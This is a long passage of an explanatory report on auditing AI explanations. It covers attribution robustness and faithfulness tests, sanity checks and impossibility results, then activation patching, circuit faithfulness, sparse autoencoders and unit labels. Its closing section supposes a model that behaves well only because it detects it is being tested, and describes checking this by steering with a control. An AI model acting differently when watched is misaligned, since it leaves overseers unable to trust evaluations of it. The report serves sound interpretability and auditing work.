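**The size of the change.** In the first warning-sign example, altering each sign by up to 0.004 never swaps the slopes, so Vanilla Gradient looks perfectly stable, but altering them by up to 0.02 can reverse the explanation completely. Large changes can also alter the prediction. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the classifier got about half of the copies wrong. At 0.06 it got 85% wrong, so a test at that level mostly compares explanations of different predictions.

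Mehrpanah and colleagues use a similarity measure that compares only the direction of two explanations, because software usually rescales heat maps before displaying them. If the declined applicant's attributions shrank from +2 and −3 to +0.2 and −0.3, the measure would show no change. Ignoring size is reasonable for a heat map, but not for a letter that tells her how many points she lost.

A provider can truthfully report either the largest change in an explanation or the average change, and the two can be very different. If the slopes change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0 at one nearby input in a hundred, and stay the same at the rest, the largest change is 1.41 and the average is 0.014.

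A longer search for the worst case can raise the largest change found, but never lower it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. The shorter search favoured LIME and SHAP, so it can't explain why they did worse. But a provider could make its preferred method look more robust by giving it a shorter search than the others.

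The pass mark gives the provider one more choice, especially if it sets the mark after seeing the results. To prevent this, the bank and the auditor can agree on the following before anyone runs the test:

- which inputs to test, and how far to change them;
- how much the model's output may change before a pair no longer counts;
- the similarity measure, and whether to report the average, the maximum or both;
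- the number of evaluations and reruns, equal for every method;
- the pass mark, and the faithfulness and accuracy results to publish beside it.

How people will use a loan letter determines some of these choices. If the bank rounds incomes to the nearest 100 euros, the test should change incomes by at least 50 euros, the largest error that rounding can cause. If the letter lists three reasons, the auditor should count how often those three change. The bank should also report results for several sizes of change, so that readers can see whether the explanation passed only at the size the bank chose.

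## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an auditor changes the model, or removes the features listed as important in the explanation, and checks whether the result fits the explanation. A bank's letter that gives income as the reason for every rejection would stay the same even if the bank replaced its model with random numbers, so the letter doesn't describe the model.

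### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced two such tests for heat maps. In the model randomisation test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heat maps of the same image before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't depend on what the trained network learned. Replacing the loan formula's weights with random values of 0.4 and 1.1 would change Vanilla Gradient's answer from (2, −3) to (0.4, 1.1), so the method would pass.

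The researchers randomised either one layer on its own or all layers successively, starting at the output. In the data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

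Vanilla Gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights the places where a network's last convolutional layer detects patterns that raise the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed. The maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Both methods had done well on other quality measures, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

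For integrated gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the sizes of the attributions still resembled the originals. But the signs were scrambled, so the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels zero attribution under any weights, so a handwritten digit on a black background shows up in the map whatever the network has learned. A larger change counts in a method's favour, so a provider could make these methods look better by reporting only the correlation between the signed values.

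### How much a pass or a failure proves

A method can pass the randomisation test without being faithful. Suppose a program uses the model's weights to seed a random number generator and colours pixels at random. New weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps are faithful to the model.

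*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a failure can also mislead, because the result depends on the images. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, a faithful map and an edge map may both trace the object, so even a faithful map may change little for a random network. The paper's revised test used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight the object that determines the label and should look different for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

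How researchers choose the random weights also matters, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The study suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, so a gradient map could change partly because it has become noisier. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises starting the randomization at the output. In the early stages of that order, the lower layers keep their trained weights and may still detect feathers, so even a faithful map may keep marking the bird.

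The test can still rule out a method. If the method gives the same map for the trained network and a fully random network on images where a faithful map should change, that map is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Removing features and keeping them

In a *deletion test*, the auditor removes the highest-ranked features first and records how fast the model's confidence falls. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) summarise the result as an area under a curve:

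Deletion AUC = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top fraction f) df

P is the probability that the model gives to c, the class it originally predicted for image x. A low value is better, because it means that confidence fell early. In this invented example, two heat maps rank the same pixels differently:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
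| Confidence, second map | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

An *insertion test* starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

For a letter that names only a few reasons, two simpler tests are more useful. A test of *necessity* removes the cited features and checks whether the decision changes. A test of *sufficiency* keeps only the cited features and checks whether the decision stays the same. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk score is above 5, and the score is the larger of two numbers, one for late payments and one for overdrafts. An applicant has 6 for both, and her letter cites only overdrafts. If her overdrafts fell to 0, her score would still be 6, so overdrafts are not necessary for the refusal. If her late payments fell to 0 instead, her score would also stay at 6, so overdrafts are sufficient.

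If the score were the smaller of the two signs, the results would be reversed, and overdrafts would be necessary for the refusal but not sufficient. A lender that reports only one test can choose the one its letter passes. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing her overdrafts would get her the loan needs the test of necessity.

### When the test shares the explanation's baseline

To remove a feature, the tester has to replace it with something, and the choice can make the test circular. The declined loan applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a score of 4. The table shows what happens when a tester replaces one of her values at a time:

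| Replacement values | Score after replacing income | Score after replacing debt | Attributions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 4, debt 1) | 2 | 7 | income +2, debt −3 |
| Average approved applicant (income 7, debt 2) | 8 | 4 | income −4, debt 0 |

Replacing her debt with the average applicant's changes the score by 3, as the attribution of −3 predicts. Replacing it with the approved average leaves the score unchanged, which matches the attribution of 0. Both explanations are correct, but each passes only the test that uses its own baseline. This is also why Stiller and colleagues' faithfulness scores barely changed between baselines whose attributions had little in common.

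A circular test can still catch a miscalculated or invented number. If the bank compared her with the average applicant and reported −0.5 for debt, the change of 3 points would expose the error. But the test can't show that the bank chose a suitable comparison. The auditor should therefore pick the replacement values to fit the claim, before seeing any attributions.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

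Deleting part of an input often produces one unlike anything in the training data. If a classifier loses confidence when a tester blacks out part of a photograph, it may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the black patch.

More realistic replacements can put the deleted evidence back. In the two-district town, ethnic origin determines postcode. Suppose the bank uses the formula that penalises only the southern postcode. If a tester replaces a southern applicant's postcode with one that fits her ethnic origin, the replacement is the same postcode, so her score doesn't change. Postcode would then appear irrelevant, although the whole penalty depends on it.

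Retraining avoids some of these problems. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far its accuracy falls. The test cases then have the same gaps as the training data, but the test measures a different model from the one being explained. If the tester deletes postcode in the town, the new model can use ethnic origin and be just as accurate, so postcode again looks unimportant.

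The shape of the gaps can also reveal what the image shows. If a heat map accurately traces a boot, deleting the marked pixels leaves a boot-shaped hole, which the new model can learn to recognise. Its accuracy then stays high, which counts against the map even though the map is accurate. Retraining also takes a lot of computing. Comparing five methods at five levels of deletion with three random seeds requires 75 training runs, and the result is an average that can't confirm the explanation in any one applicant's letter.

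### An audit of industrial inspection models

Jia and colleagues used deletion tests to audit networks that inspect semiconductor wafers. Their dataset has about 173,000 labelled maps showing which chips on a wafer failed, and the networks name the defect pattern, if there is one. The researchers expected a heat map to be more faithful if its method reads the parts of the network that carry information to the decision, so they matched the methods to the architectures:

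- ViT-Tiny is a transformer in which every part of the image can exchange information with every other part. They explained it with *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all its layers.
- Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps its features in a spatial grid. They explained it with Grad-CAM, which needs such a grid.
- ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, which also keep a grid, so they used Grad-CAM for these too.

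They also deleted pixels in random order as a control, and tried replacing deleted pixels with a blurred version of the image instead of zeros. As a further comparison they used RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high values to areas whose presence keeps the model confident. The table shows the deletion AUC for one trained version of each network on 198 wafers:

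| Network | Matched method, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Matched method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With zeros, attention rollout did much better than random order. Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the same ViT-Tiny network and got a score of 0.492, about the same as random order, so the difference came from the explanation method rather than the network. Averages over three trained versions of each network gave the same ranking.

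The random control is the most useful part of the audit because it shows that the two convolutional networks' Grad-CAM maps ranked pixels no better than chance. ResNet18+CBAM's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every type of defect. DenseNet121's maps would have looked excellent in a robustness test alone, because they barely changed when the researchers slightly rotated or shifted the wafer images or added a little noise (the median similarity was about 0.99 out of 1).

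With blurring, ResNet18+CBAM ranked first and ViT-Tiny fell to third, just ahead of Swin-Tiny. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for wafers because zero stands for the background, while a blurred defect may still be recognisable. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that zeros in the middle of a wafer can create patterns the networks never saw in training.

RISE scored best when the test replaced parts of the image with zeros, and it has been recommended as a reference for audits. But RISE also hides parts of the image by setting them to zero, which may account for some of its advantage. An auditor should repeat the comparison with another replacement value.

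But sharing a replacement value doesn't guarantee a good score. On MVTec AD, a dataset of product photographs, RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938 and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks tested with both. ResNet18+CBAM had the best matched score, 0.413, and ViT-Tiny the worst, 0.770. The cause of the reversal is unclear, because the researchers tested only one trained version of each network and these networks had already been trained on other photographs. They conclude that a faithfulness score describes a combination of model, method and replacement value. So if a firm advertises its heat maps with a score from another product line, that score is very weak evidence that the heat maps are faithful.

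### Models with a planted cause

The MVTec photographs come with outlines of the real defects, but a heat map that matches them is not necessarily faithful to the model. The outlines show where the product is damaged, and a classifier may rely on something else, such as the lighting. ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped most with the defects, yet they had the worst deletion score among the matched methods.

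Researchers can build the cause of a model's decisions into the model, so that they know the right answer in advance. The digit-and-shape images are one example. Another is the set of models that Rawal and colleagues used, which decided every case by race or gender alone. The tester can then compare the explanation with the known cause without deleting anything.

A bank could run this test by planting a known cause in a copy of its own model. Suppose the copy subtracts 2 points from the score of the one in ten applications whose number ends in 7. With all applicants as background data, the correct marginal SHAP value for an affected applicant's number is −2 × 0.9 = −1.8. If the bank's explanation software leaves the number out of that applicant's letter, the auditor has found a serious fault. If the bank plants the cause by changing the training data instead, someone must first query the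 trained copy to confirm that it learned the penalty.

A method that finds such an obvious cause may still fail on the real model, where causes are often weak, overlap or matter only in combination. It may find a single feature behind every decision but miss one that slightly affects a few. The auditor can make the test harder by shrinking the penalty to 0.2 points, or by attaching it to a feature that usually accompanies a southern postcode. She should also run the software on an unaltered copy to see how often it reports a cause that isn't there.

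These changes bring the test closer to the real model, but the auditor can plant only causes she has thought of. A failure on an easy case is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses the only feature a model uses, there is little reason to trust it on a model that uses fifty.

### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

Some failures would remain even if every method passed these tests. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rank related features differently. In the two-district town, a faithful ranking puts postcode above ethnic origin for one formula and below it for another. A ranking that stays the same for both formulas is unfaithful to one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

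Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a common use of attributions, predicting what happens if a feature changes. The earlier example of a lender that scores people by age shows the problem. Compare a 40-year-old with a baseline of age 60 at two lenders:

| Age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Attribution at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | +2 |
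| Second lender's score | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | +2 |

Her age gets an attribution of +2 at both lenders, because she scores 5 and a 60-year-old scores 3. But being slightly older would raise her score at the first lender and lower it at the second. Somebody who sees only the +2 and guesses "raise" 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time about the first lender and 30% about the second. Whatever rule he uses, the two percentages add up to 100%, as they would if he ignored the attribution.

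The theorem extends this example to many features and to any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant. It makes these assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline.
- The method is *linear* in the following sense: if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
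- The baseline or background data includes values outside the range that the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough.

Under these assumptions, nobody who relies on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than guessing. The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful attributions for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method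 did much better than guessing on images.

The theorem does not cover several cases. If the user knows that the model is linear, an attribution can reveal its coefficients. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. In the experiments, the researchers found the right answers by changing one feature at a time and running the network on 20 altered copies of each input. At 20 queries per feature, an auditor could test fourteen features with 280 queries per applicant.

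Even given the theorem, the +2 correctly compares the applicant with a 60-year-old. It misleads when somebody reads it as a prediction of what would happen if she were 41.

### How much one explanation reveals about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally when an explanation tells a recipient something substantial about the model. They begin with all the models that she considers possible and that give her actual output. They then keep only the models for which the explanation would also be valid. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less flexible than the original one, which they measure by its *Rademacher complexity*:

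R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

F is the set of models, the xᵢ are n random inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value is high if, for almost any random labels, the set contains a model that fits them.

Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a linear formula. If it tells her that her score is 4 and that the slopes are 2 and −3, she can work out the whole formula. If the model could be any smooth function, the same slopes describe only her exact position, and the score could behave differently at an income of 5.01. The main results follow this pattern:

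| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slopes are limited and change slowly |
| Marginal SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| A rule that covers similar cases, with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| A counterfactual from an ordinary search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited |

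The proofs assume perfect calculations and don't depend on whether the provider is honest, so better software would not change the negative results.

A provider can also make an explanation informative by adding a guarantee that extends it to similar applicants. A rule with no exceptions is informative even for trees of any depth, and so is a counterfactual that is provably the nearest. Both describe a region around the applicant. A gradient becomes informative if the provider guarantees that it changes slowly nearby and the model's slopes are limited.

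Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations, and they doubt that these explanations are suitable under the AI Act. This conclusion is too strong in the case of an applicant who mainly wants a loan, because a true counterfactual can help her get one even if it reveals almost nothing about how the bank treats others. It is much more convincing in the case of an auditor who hopes to learn about the whole model from a few letters. The negative results hold for any number of letters if each one is uninformative.

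They argue that it makes sense to judge an explanation method by what it reveals beyond a single case, because the methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs. This is their answer to the objection that an explanation only has to account for one decision, and it is a good reason to test methods on many cases.

The positive results are also limited, because the definition doesn't measure how much an explanation reveals. A bank could make its SHAP values formally informative by disclosing that its decision tree has at most 30 levels. Such a tree can sort applicants into more than a billion groups, so an auditor might still learn almost nothing about the model from the SHAP values.

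## Choices that shape accounts of a model's internal workings

An auditor who learns little from attributions might prefer an account of what happens inside the model. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out which parts of a neural network produce a behaviour, and how. They can read and change every number inside the network, but they still have to choose which inputs to use, how to change the numbers and how to measure the result.

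Most accounts of a model's internal workings take one of two forms. One describes a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections said to perform a task. In a language model, the components are usually *attention heads*, which move information between words, and *MLP layers*, which process the information at each word. The other describes patterns in the network's activity, such as one that appears whenever a text cites a court case. Researchers often find these patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity as a few active units, each ideally with a fixed meaning. Researchers call these patterns "features", but "units" is clearer here because the patterns differ from input features, such as those in a loan application.

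### Patching and ablation

*Activation patching* tests whether a component matters by moving its activity from one run of the model to another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activity of its components.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
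3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but give one component its stored activity from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component is important for producing the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every component.

In *ablation*, a researcher removes a component's contribution and checks what the model loses. As with the deletion tests for pixels, she has to replace what she removes with something. Suppose a component adds 5 to an output, whatever the input. Replacing its contribution with zero lowers the output by 5, but replacing it with its mean over many inputs changes nothing, because the mean is also 5. Both results are correct, because the component raises the output but doesn't contribute to differences in output between inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a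 component.

A third option, *resampling*, inserts the component's activity from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activity, while resampling averages the effects of many insertions. Suppose a component produces +3 for half of all inputs and −3 for the rest, and the network then squares the number. The result is always 9, and resampling doesn't change it, so the component seems irrelevant. Mean ablation inserts 0, which the component never produces, and the result drops from 9 to 0.

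The direction of a patch also affects which components a researcher finds. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring a component in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and damaging it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components at once, damaging either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so a researcher who only restores single components would miss both. Damaging components can also mislead, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss, and a component that normally contributes to the behaviour then looks unnecessary.

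### How these choices changed published circuits

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a group of attention heads that they believed performed this task.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the heads again, damaging the prompt either by adding random noise to the model's representation of a name or by swapping in another name. The two methods identified different heads. With noise, a head that earlier work had shown to be helpful appeared harmful on two of their three measures. They suspect that noise puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Some heads normally copy the correct name, and on undamaged prompts they gave it 0.58 of their attention on average, but with noise they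 split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

The measure of success also affected which heads the researchers found. One head lowers the model's preference for the correct name. After a name swap, the correct name had a probability of only 3%, so restoring a component could lower it by 3 percentage points at most. The researchers counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which required a fall of 2.7 points. This head caused a fall of 2.2 points, so they missed it. They found it using the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, because this gap has no such lower limit.

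Even the choice of word to replace affected the results. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main copying heads when they changed the second "John", but they found all three with almost every method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda also revisited a claim about where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, processes facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with a swapped landmark the peak was hardly visible. Across their tests, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. The original study had also patched several neighbouring layers together, which produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, which is sensible but leaves open which words to swap.

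Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the published GPT-2 circuit. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and lower scores when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of means. Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

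Part of the variation came from whether researchers averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If a researcher averages first, the circuit recovers 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. If she calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages those, she gets (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score.

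Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer with a known program built into it. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Like the component that always adds 5, this connection is essential if the researcher ablates with zeros and irrelevant if she resamples. An earlier study had concluded that three circuit-finding programs made mistakes on this model, but the programs had used resampling, while the correct answer was defined by ablating with zeros. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct answer by resampling too, all three programs made no mistakes. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task, much as a baseline partly defines what an attribution measures.

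### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

Later work has found the same sensitivity elsewhere. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing or resampling the activations of the same neurons gave completely conflicting results. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees in response.

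The broadest test so far is by Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*. He combined published options for seven choices, including the ablation method, the measure of success and the size threshold, into 15,840 analyses of the GPT-2 name task. Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the AI Act, saying whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. He then counted how often two analyses led to different statements:

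| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73% |
| Only those with the same measure of success | 59% |
| Circuits of equal size, statement about layers only | 27% |
| Random circuits of equal size, statement about layers only | 38% |

The 73% figure exaggerates the problem because circuit size depends heavily on the analyst's settings, and a statement that mentions size will change with it. More than half of the analyses also produced no circuit, and one of the four measures of success accounted for 52% of those that did. The 27% is a fairer estimate of disagreement about where the behaviour happens. It is lower than the rate for random circuits, so the method does find something. But a company could have chosen to name the late layers using about 44% of the analyses that gave a result, or the early layers using about 48%.

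Mahale studied one small model and one task. He also counted every combination of settings equally, although replacing activations with zeros and resampling them address partly different questions. Some of the disagreement would disappear if each statement included the question it was meant to answer, but short filings may well omit it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Fixing every setting would still not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

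The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from a procedure and searching the network for it. XOR can be calculated as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A procedure matches the network if changing an intermediate step in the procedure always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. The researchers tested two candidate procedures on one network, and both matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

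These networks are tiny, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can also be faithful to the same behaviour in language models. The proof relies on the fact that different sets of contributions can have nearly the same sum. If four components contribute 4, 1, 3 and 2 to a score, the first pair and the last pair both add up to 5. The proof shows that such alternatives exist, but not how often they occur. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that they were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

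Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. That works for an engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour and can test whether her change succeeds, but it doesn't help an auditor deciding whether a model uses ethnic origin, because one faithful circuit may include a component that responds to ethnic origin and another may not.

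Another reply is that circuits that look different can still carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues. Mahale rejects this for his own circuits because they got different examples right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The least accurate circuits were right only about half the time, so they hardly performed the task. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 90.5% of examples, so kappa is close to zero despite the high agreement. The low kappa means that the circuits' mistakes are mostly unrelated, but they could still share a mechanism on the examples they get right.

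### Autoencoders trained with different seeds

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of one unit:

activity ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions d so that a few nonzero strengths s reproduce the activity closely. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 3. One autoencoder may describe this with two units, one for each neuron, and another with a single unit for "both neurons active". Both descriptions are exact, but a reader would count two concepts in the first and one in the second.

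Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched each unit in one autoencoder with a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). The two autoencoders shared 42% of their units for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

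The amount of overlap depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of units were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders of an older type that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more units.

Some of the unshared units capture real patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, although its closest partner in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. A single autoencoder therefore misses patterns that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the units are a useful way to divide a network's activity but should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

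### How a unit gets its label

To label a unit, researchers usually collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They can then test the label by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, which new passages activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose tested labels on 100 passages that activated each unit and 100 that didn't, and the average score was 0.72.

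The choice of passages can make a label look much better than it is. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 passages out of a million. The 100 that activate it most strongly are all about bank loans, but only 300 of the 1,000 are. The rest are about library books, borrowed tools and so on. Suppose also that 2% of the inactive passages mention bank loans. The label "bank loans" then performs as follows:

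| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 strongest passages and 100 inactive ones | 99% correct |
| 100 random active passages and 100 inactive ones | 64% correct |
| Share of all passages about bank loans that activate the unit | 1.5% |

The last figure is so low because nearly 20,000 passages that don't activate the unit are also about bank loans. A laboratory that used this unit to detect talk of bank loans would miss almost all of it, even though a page of the unit's strongest examples would look flawless.

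A unit can also fail to activate on something that fits its label because a more specific unit activates instead. An autoencoder may have one unit for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general unit may then stay inactive on "lion". A unit labelled "deception" could similarly stay inactive on some kinds of deception.

A good label score doesn't even show that the model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights, a version of the randomisation test for heat maps. Their main finding is the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). One plausible reason is that an untrained network still receives real text. The word "loan" produces similar activity each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "loan" unit in a network that has learned nothing.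 The result is a criticism of the scores, and units from trained networks may still be meaningful. To test whether a unit is meaningful, researchers can change its activity and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

### A proposal to make this research auditable

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues proposed a shared system for checking such claims. They were partly responding to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right. They want a public platform where researchers post criticisms, failed replications and partial results, and experts gradually turn the lessons into guidelines.

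In an invented medical example from Lan and colleagues, a study claims to have found the components that make a model label a patient's description as urgent. The study measures success by the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that patching a component raises this probability from 20% to 30%, but also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 20% to 30%. Patching has then made both labels more likely at the expense of other words, without affecting the choice between them. The auditors in the example find this kind of problem when they recalculate with the logit difference, and they reject the study's main claim.

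Lan and colleagues also sketch a way to grade the claim that a circuit is *minimal*, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. Software would score the claim using the circuit's size, whether it performs the task and how much performance falls when each connection is removed. It would then convert the score to a grade from A to E, with cut-offs between 0.95 and 0.60. They offer this as an illustration and don't grade a real circuit. The grade would also depend on the ablation method. A component that always adds 5 looks necessary if its output is replaced with zero, but removable if its output is replaced with its mean, which is also 5, so the same circuit could get two different grades.

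Their checklist for minimal circuits is more practical. It has ten items:

- the explanation claims that the circuit is minimal or sparse;
- the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour;
- its parts are necessary;
- it is small;
- the result holds on new data;
- the examples are not hand-picked;
- interventions such as patching support the claim;
- the researchers compared the result with a suitable null baseline;
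- they repeated the analysis with other random seeds;
- they explored ties when removing components.

When a program removes unnecessary parts of a model one by one, the order of removal can determine which circuit it finds. Suppose components A and B do the same job and either one is enough. If the program removes A first, B becomes necessary and stays in the circuit, and if it removes B first, A stays. Both circuits are minimal, but readers of a report that shows only one won't know that the other exists.

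Lan and colleagues tried the checklist on one toy explanation of the GPT-2 name circuit. A language model read the text and marked eight items as satisfied, but not the items on seeds and ties. The trial shows how the tool works but not how often it makes mistakes. The tool looks for evidence only in the written explanation and doesn't rerun experiments, so a provider could pass by describing tests it did badly or never did. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

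### Using internal evidence in a safety assessment

AI laboratories have a practical interest in these methods. Lan and colleagues list *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, as one application, and cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a company report on the model.

Steering can help corroborate a label if there is a control. Suppose researchers find a unit labelled "this is a test" and worry that their model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. They switch the unit off, and harmful behaviour rises from 2% to 8% of cases. To interpret this rise, they need to compare it with the effect of switching off random units of similar strength. If doing that typically raises the rate to 7%, most of the increase probably comes from disrupting the model. If the rate stays near 2%, the evidence for their worry is much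 stronger.

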